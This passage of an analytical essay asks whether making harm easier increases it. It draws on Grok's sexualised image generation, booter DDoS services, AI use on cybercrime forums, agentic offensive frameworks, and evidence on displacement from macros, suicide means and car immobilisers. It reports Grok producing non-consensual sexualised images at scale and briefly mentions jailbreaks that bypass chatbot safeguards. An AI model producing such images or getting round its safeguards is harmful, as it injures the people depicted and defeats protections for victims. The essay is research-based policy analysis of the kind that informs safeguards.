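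The restrictions covered the @Grok account, but the separate Grok app and website stayed open. Users could still generate pictures there without a subscription when the paywall went up, and AI Forensics found material there that was far more explicit than anything @Grok had posted on X. Some of the people who ran into the paywall presumably switched to the app or website. Their number is unknown, possibly even to xAI, which told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown of the harmful images made with the standalone product. The net reduction is therefore the fall on X minus an unknown amount of displacement. Pictures made in the app are private by default, so even people who switched may have done less damage unless they took the extra step of posting them.

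### Who made the pictures?

Nobody surveyed the users, so we have to infer their motives from numbers. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 accounts in eight days, and about half of them showed someone in minimal attire. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) quotes a figure of 1,880 contributors for MrDeepfakes, for years one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes. Many more people must have visited that site without contributing, and not every Grok user in the sample asked for a sexual picture. Still, the comparison suggests that Grok drew in people who had never taken part in such a community.

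Of the 19,998 people in Fontana and colleagues' data who had asked for an image, 839 had at least one confirmed case. Four fifths of these had exactly one, which is consistent with acting on a whim. But the other 170 accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and the nine most active for 20 per cent. The true concentration is probably higher, because a sample of conversations will often catch a frequent user only once. The people in the data had also remained after the paywall and the block, which should have put off casual users first. The mix in early January may therefore have been quite different. Without a count from then, the claim that most of the surge came from idle users is plausible but remains an inference.

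### Dedicated forums

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied people who already used specialised sites. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down after a company it depended on withdrew its service. The researchers treated the two events as one shock and followed three other forums for the next 23 weeks. Two were pornography sites, which they did not name, and the third was a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request sexual images.

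For each forum they built a synthetic control, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the vote. They weighted the site's other pornographic sections so that their combined activity matched that of the deepfake section before the vote. Afterward, activity in the deepfake section rose above the control, whereas it should have fallen below it if the law had deterred people. The first site gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week relative to the control, and 4chan's request board gained about 3,300 posts. On the second site, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by 103 a week, while those tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" showed no significant change.

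Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved between platforms and also grew. The evidence that the law failed to suppress activity is stronger than the evidence that the shock caused the increase. Activity on the first site began to climb in March, before the vote. The 4chan result is as extreme as the test allows, but with only ten sections to compare, a result that extreme would occur by chance one time in ten. AI image tools were improving throughout 2025, which would raise activity in deepfake sections relative to other pornography with or without a new law.

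The contrast with X fits the idea that committed people are harder to deter, but the forum users also faced a different kind of obstacle. The law raised the threat of punishment but didn't make posting harder. It gave platforms until May 2026 to set up the required removal process, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence of takedowns on any of the three sites. On X, people were first asked to pay and then refused.

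Not everyone on these forums was an expert. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86 per cent asked for a synthetic sexual image of someone, often a girlfriend, colleague or classmate, and other users made the images for free. Anyone could therefore get such an image without skill or money long before the surge on X. They only had to know about the board, post a photograph there and wait for a stranger to help. The board received about 497,000 posts of all kinds in 48 weeks, whereas Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

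## Cybercrime sold as a service

People on the 4chan board who couldn't make a fake image had a stranger make it for them. Much of cybercrime works the same way, though usually for a fee. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how this arrangement gradually developed. In the 1980s, the few people who broke into computers mostly wrote their own tools. Later, beginners could buy tools from better programmers, but these were hard to set up, so a second market developed for help with running them. From the 2000s, sellers could often make more money by keeping the tool, running it themselves and charging for the result.

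These services made attacks easier for customers but added little capability, since anyone patient enough to learn could already have carried out the same attack. Police have also closed many of the services, so researchers can see what happens when attacks become harder to order again.

### What a booter sells

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until nobody else can reach it. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical price at $10 to $20 for a month of attacks strong enough to disrupt a home connection or an unprotected website. Customers open an account, pay and fill in a web form. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions teenagers who disrupted online exams at school and gamers who knocked their opponents offline. Many customers wrongly believe that using a booter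 is legal.

*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) analysed the leaked database of the booter Asylum Stresser. In 18 months, 3,963 people paid it a total of about $35,400, and it launched 483,373 attacks. On average, each paying customer spent about $9 and launched 122 attacks, at about 7 cents an attack. A few heavy users may account for most of the attacks. But after paying, any subscriber can launch another attack with almost no effort, so booters probably increase attempts per person as well as the number of people who try.

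The customers don't seem to be experienced criminals. After police seized a group of booters in 2022 and 2023, Vu and colleagues logged visits to the seized addresses. Only about 2 per cent of visits came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's location, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post on the same research, takes this lack of precautions as a sign that typical customers are young and inexperienced. Some visitors, however, may just have been curious about the news.

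Other parts of cybercrime can now be bought too. According to Hughes and colleagues, some groups specialise in breaking into systems and selling the access, while others rent out networks of hijacked computers. Ready-made website templates, fraud scripts and attack code also circulate. Even a booter can be a resale business, in which the owner runs the storefront and a larger booter supplies the attacks. The work that remains hard is mostly dull, such as managing customers, keeping servers running and turning the proceeds into spendable money. A beginner can therefore buy an attack easily but would still struggle to build a profitable business.

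### When paying became harder

Paying is also part of the effort of using a booter. Karami and colleagues compared three booters. At the two that accepted PayPal at least some of the time, 15 and 23 per cent of registered users went on to pay. The third, Lizard Stresser, accepted only Bitcoin, and 176 of its 12,935 users (1.4 per cent) paid. The comparison is weak evidence on its own, because Lizard Stresser's operators had attracted a lot of publicity by attacking the Xbox and PlayStation networks at Christmas 2014, so many people may have signed up out of curiosity, and the leaked data covered only its first two weeks. But 42 of the 225 requests to its support desk mentioned wanting to pay by PayPal.

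PayPal later shut down accounts linked to booters. Collier and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ryan Brunt and others, which found that only 11 per cent of customers who had paid the large booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin.

This is about as close as the booter market comes to a test of effort alone, because the attacks on offer stayed the same. Most customers had already paid for attacks at least once, yet the inconvenience of using Bitcoin was apparently enough to lose nearly nine in ten of them. Some may have kept attacking people through a booter that still took PayPal, and others may have been about to leave anyway. The 11 per cent measures only how many stayed with vDOS, so the displacement share, δ, remains unknown.

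### Two waves of seizures

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating, in a joint campaign with British and Dutch police. In a second wave on 5 May 2023, US authorities seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had monitored and ranked booters for the police, studied the effects. They hosted the police notice that replaced the seized sites and logged 20.7 million requests to it. They took estimates of traffic to other booters from the analytics company Similarweb. They also followed discussions on a hacking forum and 52 Telegram channels and compared four separate records of attacks.

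Twenty-three of the 48 booters in the first wave never returned. The other 25 came back, mostly under nearly identical names, and half of them did so within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours.

The gap was only a day or two, yet the returned sites had 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than the originals. Operators announced their new addresses on Telegram, so customers who followed the right channel could find the site almost at once. Others had to search, and a major directory of booters had closed after the first wave. Three quarters of the IP addresses in the visitor logs appeared at only one seized site, which suggests that many customers didn't have a second booter in mind.

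Fear of the police could explain as much of this loss as the effort of finding the new address. Visitors to the old address found a police notice that such attacks were illegal. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) had also set up fake booters that warned people who registered, which it revealed in March 2023. A customer who saw a familiar booter at an unfamiliar address had good reason to suspect a trap.

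Vu and colleagues estimate that the first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent. Two of their four attack records come from honeypots, which are decoy machines that log attackers' attempts to misuse them. A third comes from alerts collected by the security company Netscout, and the fourth from the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. The researchers used a regression model that allows for trends and seasons. In a model of this kind, a coefficient b corresponds to a proportional change of

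exp(b) − 1.

The first-wave coefficient for the Hopscotch honeypots, −0.499, therefore means a fall of 39 per cent. The table gives the same conversion for the other records and includes the coefficients for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

| Record | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Modelled change, first wave | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
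| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters mostly use | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In two of the four records, the dip at Christmas 2021 was about as large as the one after the seizures. Vu and colleagues still think the first wave had an effect, because the 2022 drop appeared in all four records and Netscout's count of these attacks reached its lowest level. But they accept that their estimate may include the usual Christmas lull, which would make it an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

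Attack numbers recovered within about six weeks. The two largest booters, which had survived both waves, continued on their earlier trend, and most of the recovery came from small new sites. If the takedown caused the initial drop, δ was below 1 in the first weeks and close to 1 by February. The estimated effect of the police action would therefore depend on the study period, ranging from a large reduction in harm if the data ended at New Year to none if they started in March.

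The second wave had no statistically significant effect on attacks. Visits to the sites that had returned after the first wave fell by 70 per cent but recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign that the remaining customers were fewer and more committed. That fits the threshold model, since the first wave would already have put off the people with the lowest limits. But the second wave was also much smaller, and operators who had lost one address were better prepared to lose another.

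The recovery in attacks is harder to explain, because visits to the returned sites didn't recover. Casual customers may have moved within a few weeks to new booters, which the traffic data would have missed because it covered only the seized sites, their replacements and the police decoys. Alternatively, they may have left for good while a smaller number of committed customers launched more attacks each, which would mean that casual customers had never accounted for much of the harm. A few heavy users also accounted for much of the abuse on Grok. The attack counts can't settle which explanation is right, because nobody has tracked individual customers from one booter to the next.

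### Making booters harder to find

Earlier crackdowns suggest that the number of attacks depends partly on how easily people can find a booter. In October 2016 HackForums, then the main forum where booters advertised, closed its booter section and banned the adverts. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks worldwide were 30 per cent lower than expected over the next 13 weeks. In April 2018 police took down Webstresser, the largest booter of its time, and attacks fell by 21 per cent, but only for three weeks.

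The ban let existing booters keep selling attacks but removed the place where new customers compared booters. When the largest supplier was removed, people could still find plenty of others. The difference in duration therefore favours the small-obstacles view, though it compares only two events. Some of the 13-week reduction may also be due to arrests. Police arrested the operators of vDOS seven weeks before the HackForums closure, and arrested 34 people in an operation against booter users that December.

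In a broader operation in December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter addresses and announced three arrests. Attacks then fell by 32 per cent for ten weeks. Court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks fell by an estimated 40 per cent around one pair of sentencings, but other disruptions were happening at the same time, and the size of the fall varied greatly between countries.

### Police adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018 the NCA bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts warned them that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds.

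Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the US, where the adverts did not run. They set both series to 100 in June 2016 and measured the slope of each trend. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. While the adverts ran, the US slope rose to 6.8, but the UK's fell to −0.1, so attacks on the UK stopped growing. UK attacks started to grow again within a few months after the campaign ended.

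The comparison has weaknesses. The data record where victims were, not attackers, although Collier and colleagues argue that the two are usually in the same country. A British court also sentenced a man for offences linked to vDOS in the month the adverts began, but the estimated effect of that sentence in the UK lasted only three weeks, too short to explain six months without growth. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

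The adverts changed people's idea of the law but didn't make attacks any harder to order. A person who saw one could still click on the next search result and pay the same price. Collier and colleagues doubt that customers were carefully weighing the risk of punishment. They think newcomers had picked up the idea, common among booter users, that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal, and that the adverts' warning undermined this belief. Musk's joke with Grok may have had the opposite effect.

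Attacks levelled off instead of falling, so the adverts probably discouraged new customers while existing ones carried on. People who can be stopped by a search advert must have weak motives, which supports part of the small-obstacles view. The adverts' effect also makes the seizures harder to interpret, because a takedown both adds effort and shows people that the police are watching. The seizures' effect on casual customers is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the extra effort alone.

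### Why AI did little for beginners

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that AI chatbots, like booters, were letting beginners do what used to take skill. They searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for terms connected with AI, and selected 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely and later extended the search to 10 July 2026.

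They found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it was helping beginners commit technical crimes. Sellers advertised chatbots made for crime, and forum members asked for free access, but hardly anyone described getting useful results. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was no better than a mainstream chatbot with its safeguards bypassed. People who could already program saved time, mostly on routine code that wasn't specific to crime. When beginners posted AI-written attack tools, experienced members often mocked them.

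Hughes and colleagues attribute this partly to the supply of ready-made scripts and services. In the threshold model, c is the effort of the easiest route a person knows about. Suppose a ready-made script takes ten minutes to get working, and AI cuts the time needed to write a new one from a month to an hour. Then c is still ten minutes, so the number of people who try shouldn't change. The finding is therefore compatible with the small-obstacles view. It suggests that AI will attract few new offenders to crimes that someone already sells cheaply, but it is weaker evidence about crimes that nobody sells.

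The same study contains other evidence that small obstacles matter. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough difficulty and expense to hold back large-scale use, even though determined people get round them. They also found a seller who in 2023 charged $1 for a fake nude image and $40 for 50. They suggest tracking such prices over time to see how well safeguards are working. The price fell to zero when Grok generated such images for free.

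AI had more effect on schemes that earn very little per attempt, such as websites filled with advertising, social media bots and some romance scams, because saving effort makes more attempts worthwhile. But forum members complained of falling returns. People running advertising sites lost visitors to Google's AI summaries, and romance scammers reported that wary victims were harder to fool and that some potential victims preferred to talk to chatbots. In the formula for misuse, the number of attempts rose while the chance of success fell, so harm may have grown much more slowly than activity.

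In early 2026, AI-assisted coding became common on the forums, mostly using Claude. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful without expertise. Other members announced finished programs and then found that they couldn't make money from them. Writing code had become easier, but it had not been these people's main obstacle to making money from crime.

This evidence comes from what people say in public, so it may miss successful criminals, who have reasons to keep quiet, and more professional groups, which use private channels. It may also miss the people AI helps most, because a beginner who gets all the help they need from a chatbot has less reason to visit a forum. Hughes and colleagues reply that newcomers visit forums for company as well as knowledge, and that a real breakthrough would have produced a trade in guides and tools. Their argument is reasonable against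 a large hidden change before July 2026, but weaker against a small one.

### The rise since September 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using "agentic offensive frameworks". These packages, designed for testing an organisation's own defences, let AI agents search for and exploit security weaknesses.

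In its account of these packages, the NCSC said that the tools the agents use "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", but that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if an ordinary attacker could already carry out each step and the gain comes from doing all the steps together. The NCSC said the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn instantly from failure and cost little to run at scale. They exploited old weaknesses, as the title of the NCSC's warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, suggests. Much of this saves effort, though a patient person might not match the speed or thoroughness.

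The warning and the forum study could both be right. Hughes and colleagues' data end on 10 July, nearly two months before the rise began. The two sources also cover different people. The forums represent the low-skilled end of cybercrime, whereas the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using the most prominent framework. The simplest explanation is that AI made little difference to forum members up to July and more to a wider range of attackers from September.

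More reporting could account for part of the rise. Attacks with these frameworks are "noisy", meaning that they leave obvious traces, so defenders can recognise them more easily than other attacks. Once investigators know what to look for, they will label more incidents as AI-assisted. Martin gives no incident counts from the NCSC, and without a total it is impossible to tell how many of the attacks are additional. If an intruder who used to search for weaknesses by hand now has an agent do it, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises but the total stays the same. Better reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since the NCSC says that AI is making weaknesses easier to find and faster to exploit, which should let the same people carry out more successful attacks.

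The AI models had also improved. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of the frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download and run an open model. Lower prices and illegal resale affect effort and access, while better models add capability. A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which attributes the new level of risk to the progress of the most advanced models. Illegal resale doesn't explain the timing well, because Hughes and colleagues had already found an active trade in access to AI accounts.

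The remaining possibility is that attacks became easy enough for many people who had previously not bothered. Free frameworks and cheap models could have done this together even if neither would have alone, much as booters did by combining attack software, servers and customer support in one subscription. This would also explain why attackers are exploiting old weaknesses, which may not have been worth the trouble before. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that organisations had been tolerating weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit at scale.

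However, this kind of threshold could apply to either victims or attackers. If attacks on small or obscure organisations have become worthwhile, existing criminals could account for the whole rise without any newcomers. Some of the NCSC's other statements support this explanation. The NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but not to change their basic goals, according to its annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, links the growing danger to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

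Stronger models and easier packaging probably both contributed, so the autumn of 2026 is a poor test of whether ease of use alone increases harm. The vDOS customers who wouldn't switch to Bitcoin are better evidence, although they are far fewer and did less harm. Incident records could still separate the two explanations. If lower effort drew in new attackers, investigators should find many people with no history of intrusion, including some using frameworks and models that were available before the summer. If the models' new abilities were responsible, attacks using older models should have stayed roughly level while those using the latest ones increased.

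## When harm is made harder: giving up or switching to another way

Nobody tracked the booters' customers after the police seizures, so we don't know how many gave up and how many went elsewhere. The strongest objection to the small-obstacles view is that nearly everyone goes elsewhere, which would put the displacement share, δ, close to 1. Researchers have found very different amounts of switching after changes that made email attacks, car theft, other crimes and suicide harder.

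### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside an Office document that automates a repeated task. Criminals used to email documents containing malicious macros and persuade recipients to turn them on. In October 2021, Microsoft announced that it would block one older type of macro by default. In February 2022, it announced that it would also block VBA macros, the other main type, by default in files from the internet. Both changes began to reach users in 2022.

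Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that, in the email attacks the security company analysed, campaigns with macro attachments fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, campaigns that used container files (such as compressed folders) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175 per cent, and those that used shortcuts rose by 1,675 per cent. At least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracked had started using shortcuts since February 2022.

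It is tempting to conclude that the attackers more than made up for the loss. But a rise of 1,675 per cent turns one campaign into about 18, or four into 71, so it says little without the starting number. If there were M macro campaigns at the start and C campaigns of the other kinds, then

δ = (1.75 × C) / (0.66 × M) ≈ 2.65 × C/M.

The table shows how much the answer depends on C, for an invented starting point of 100 macro campaigns, which fall to 34.

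| Other campaigns at the start | Other campaigns at the end | Increase | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 0.27 |
| 38 | 104.5 | 66.5 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 165 | 105 | 1.6 |

In Dataconomy's *Microsoft blocks macros vs cybercriminals* (2022), Proofpoint's Sherrod DeGrippo reports just under 70 campaigns using VBA macros in October 2021 and slightly more than 21 in June 2022. The increase in other kinds of campaign would have fully offset this drop if there had been about 28 of them at the start.

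Even a complete set of counts would only approximate δ, because campaigns vary widely in size and one campaign can use several file types. FutureCIO reports that the group behind the malware Emotet sent over 25 million messages in 2022, more than twice as many as the next largest sender. A proper measurement would count computers infected or money stolen through any route and compare the total with a forecast of what it would have been without the block.

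Still, many attackers almost certainly switched. Proofpoint calls the change one of the largest shifts in email attacks in recent history, and attackers began switching before the block had reached everyone. The switch did slow some of them down. Emotet was active only intermittently in 2022 and, according to FutureCIO, was slow to adapt. Attackers are still changing methods. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes them expanding into workplace chat, although the company also detected 7.6 billion phishing emails that quarter.

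### Domestic gas and suicide

In the 1960s and 1970s, Britain's domestic gas supply gradually became non-toxic, for reasons unrelated to suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, found that gas accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Over the same years, total suicides there fell from 5,714 to 3,693 a year, while suicides kept increasing in most other European countries.

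If everyone had switched to another method, the total would have stayed about the same. These figures imply that suicides involving gas fell by roughly 2,290 a year and all others rose by about 265, which gives a δ of about 0.1. But the result depends on the years chosen. *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, Lester's review of research on access to lethal means, gives totals for 1958 and 1977. Between those years, suicides involving gas fell by 2,629 and others rose by 1,275, so δ is 0.48.

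Both calculations treat the whole rise in other suicides as switching, which is doubtful. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicides not involving gas rose and fell with unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88. If unemployment caused some of the rise, that part would have happened anyway, and the true δ would be lower. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two series that climb over 25 years will correlate, and Kreitman and Platt think the link is largely indirect.

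The main criticism is that the overall suicide rate didn't fall in Scotland or the Netherlands when their gas changed. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argue that suicide was already becoming more common there, which hid the effect, but they could not rule out switching. Lester's later analyses found signs of switching in the Netherlands but none in Scotland, Northern Ireland or Switzerland. Across 12 studies of restrictions on means other than firearms, Lester counted nine with no sign of switching, two with some and one unclear. Lester and various colleagues wrote all 12 studies, and most do not adjust for other social changes.

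Clarke and Mayhew argued that if blocking an opportunity can prevent even suicide, which people assume to be deeply motivated, it should work at least as well against theft or vandalism. The inference is weaker for organised crime, because even an intense suicidal crisis can pass, so a delay can save a life, whereas a fraudster will still want money next month. Homicide is closer than suicide to AI misuse, because the victim is someone else, but the evidence on homicide is mixed. Lester lists 17 analyses of gun availability and homicide. Nine found fewer gun homicides where guns were scarcer, seven did not and one was unclear. Only one of the 17 clearly showed killers using other weapons instead.

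### Engine immobilisers

An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without its key. The EU made immobilisers compulsory in new cars from October 1998, and the share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20 to 100 per cent in four years. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) treated this as a natural experiment, because whether a car had the device depended on when it was built and not on how attractive it was to thieves. Using records of cars stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, they compared the theft rates of cars built before and after the change for 24 models, adjusting for the calendar year and the car's age, model and year of manufacture.

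They report that the device cut a car's risk of theft by 72 per cent, that the risk for older cars without it rose by 26 per cent, and that the net reduction was 46 per cent. They conclude that a little less than a third of the drop had shifted to older cars. These figures are coefficients from a model of the logarithm of the theft rate, which approximate percentages only when they are small. Converting them with exp(b) − 1, as for the booter attacks, gives 51, 30 and 37 per cent. Cars with the device were stolen 51 per cent less than older cars on the road at the same time, but only 37 per cent less than before the change, because thieves had turned to the older cars. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40 per cent.

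"A third" also describes risk per car, whereas δ counts thefts, so δ depends on how many older cars are left. Suppose that all cars started with the same theft rate. If half of them have immobilisers, a 37 per cent fall for that half and a 30 per cent rise for the rest make δ about 0.8. If nine tenths have immobilisers, the same percentages make δ about 0.09. Thieves could switch easily while there were plenty of unprotected cars, and less easily as those cars were scrapped. The 30 per cent is an estimate, and the true rise could be anywhere from about zero to two thirds.

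The device protected cheap cars best. Theft fell by about half in the two cheapest classes, by under 30 per cent in the two middle ones, and by a statistically insignificant 15 per cent among executive cars. Van Ours and Vollaard think this is because cheap cars parked on the street attract joyriders and people who want a lift home after a night out, while professionals prefer cars they can sell. Professionals could get around the device by stealing the key or taking the car away on a truck, and after about ten years thieves learned how to defeat it. The explanation fits the small-obstacles view, but it rests on anecdotes from police investigators because the data did not identify the thieves.

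Thieves could also have moved on to other crimes. Motorcycle theft fell throughout the period, so they probably didn't switch to stealing motorcycles in large numbers, but van Ours and Vollaard did not examine other offences.

### Reviews of crime prevention

A single case may be unusual, but *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a specific crime harder or riskier to commit. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the evaluations' 574 checks for side effects. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or ways that the measure hadn't targeted. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits, and it makes δ negative. One explanation is that offenders don't know where the new measures end, so they avoid the whole area.

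*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for police, breaks down the results of 572 checks by what the offender might change.

| What offenders might change | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

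The 26 per cent measures how often researchers found displacement, so it is not a value for δ. In Guerette's example, a project prevents 100 crimes in one area while 50 more occur in another. That would count as one finding of displacement, but δ is 0.5 and the project still prevents 50 crimes overall. Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data to compare the amounts. In those, on average, less crime moved to other places than was prevented.

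The coding was also fairly loose. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and the numbers are only a general guide.

For software, the bigger problem is that fewer than a tenth of the evaluators' checks were for new methods, which is what the macro attackers adopted, while nearly half were for moves to nearby places. Guerette warns that researchers may miss offenders who move to another jurisdiction or to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. The review is good evidence against assuming that all crime moves, but it can't be used to estimate δ for an online service whose users can find a rival with a single search.

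### Friction in digital products

WhatsApp tried to slow the spread of false rumours by letting users forward a message to at most five others at once. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated the effect with an epidemic model based on WhatsApp data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limit delayed the spread considerably but did not stop highly viral content from travelling through public groups.

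This is what one would expect from such a small obstacle. Somebody who wants to reach twenty people can forward the message four times. A rumour also keeps spreading as long as each recipient passes it on to more than one new person on average, which a limit of five allows. The delay may still be useful if it gives others time to correct the rumour. Because the study is a simulation, it can show what the limit could do, but not how real users responded to it.

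*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros et al., 2021) describes an experiment in which Twitter asked some users to reconsider when they were about to post something offensive. They cancelled 9 per cent of these tweets and revised 22 per cent, and 37 per cent of the revisions were less offensive than the original. The prompt therefore got people to withdraw or soften about 17 per cent of the tweets (9 + 0.22 × 37).

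Over the whole experiment, users who received prompts posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets. This figure is more useful for estimating displacement, because it would include an insult that somebody cancelled and then posted later, but it does not include insults posted on other sites. The prompt both added a step and told people that their tweet might be offensive, so the 6 per cent is not the effect of effort alone.

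Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tried something similar with an AI model. They were concerned with overreliance on AI answers, which can cause accidents, rather than with misuse. Their 100 participants took a short quiz and then answered multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. They could press a button to see the model's answer. Among the 53 assigned to the friction condition, those who had scored higher than the model on a topic in the quiz had to press a second button to see its answers on that topic. Above that button, they were shown both scores and asked whether they really wanted to see the answer.

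People in this group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. Unexpectedly, they also looked less often in biology, where nobody had to press a second button because no participant had outscored the model. The designers of the friction didn't want it to reduce use there. The model was right about 90 per cent of the time in biology, compared with 67 per cent for the participants, so consulting it less was probably a mistake.

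Collins and colleagues suggest that participants who read that the model was poor at mathematics may have assumed it was poor at everything. They may also have become more confident in themselves. Under either explanation, the message mattered more than the extra click, and one participant called the message "a major factor". The experiment used an old model, which Collins and colleagues had deliberately made worse on two topics. The participants also had little at stake and could simply guess. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a small prompt can change habits than that it would stop somebody with a reason to do harm.

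### What predicts switching

Guerette names three influences on whether offenders switch: how motivated they are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether there are other opportunities within reach. The threshold model from earlier leads to much the same list. Suppose that the easiest route to a harmful act takes effort c₁ and the next easiest takes c₂. An obstacle then makes the first route harder than the second. Everyone whose limit was above c₁ used to attempt the act, and now only those with limits above c₂ do. If each attempt does the same damage, then

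δ = exp(−c₂/m) / exp(−c₁/m) = exp(−(c₂ − c₁)/m).

So δ depends on how much extra effort the next route takes relative to m, the average effort people are willing to spend. That is why δ was close to 0 for casual people and close to 1 for committed ones in the earlier example.

The formula leaves out time, and a person's motive may fade before they find a new route. If the search takes time t and motives last d on average, fading at a constant rate, δ has to be multiplied by exp(−t/d). With a one-day search, this factor is about 0.02 for impulses that last six hours on average and over 0.99 for a business that lasts two years. This may be why the gas case and the macro case came out so differently. A crisis can be strong enough to overcome great effort but still pass quickly, while a criminal group's motive persists.

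Close substitutes reduce c₂ − c₁. The macro attackers only had to change the file they attached, and could keep using their mailing lists and persuading recipients to open attachments. A joyrider whose usual method no longer worked on new cars needed either an older car or a different skill.

Being organised and paid matters because a new method has to be learned only once. If learning it takes ten days, that adds ten days of effort for a person who uses it once, but only about 15 minutes per attempt for a gang that uses it a thousand times. Gangs can also sell what they have learned, which lowers c₂ for everybody else. A δ measured in the first month after a change may therefore be too low, as the recovery in booter attacks suggests.

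For AI misuse, these factors suggest a δ near 1 for fraud groups that have several models to choose from. It should be much lower for someone who wants to make a fake nude on a whim, unless they already have another tool on their phone that will do it.

### Does the evidence also apply to removing effort?

Nearly all of these cases involve making something harder, while questions about AI are usually about making something easier. In the threshold model the direction makes no difference, because the people who start when less effort is needed are exactly those who would stop if the old effort were restored. Real changes are less symmetrical, for several reasons.

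People notice an obstacle as soon as they run into it, but they have to hear about a new convenience before they can use it, as the delay before the Grok surge suggests. Short studies of a new convenience may therefore underestimate its effect.

Added obstacles also tend to signal that the behavior is unacceptable, as Twitter's prompt and the booter seizures did. People do not normally take the removal of a step from an AI product as a sign that misuse has become acceptable. Evidence from obstacles may therefore overstate the effect of effort alone.

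Once an act has been easy for a while, some people have gained the skill, contacts or income to continue when it gets harder. Those people would never have started if it had stayed hard. Restoring an obstacle would then reverse only part of the increase in harm that removing it had caused, so a study that measured the effect of restoring it would underestimate the effect of removing it.

There is little direct evidence on what happens when an obstacle to harm is removed. Lester reports that in Japan and Northern Ireland, one means of suicide became more widely available for unrelated reasons. Deaths by that means and by other means both rose, so people had not simply switched to it. But because suicide was increasing generally, the greater availability may not have caused the rise.

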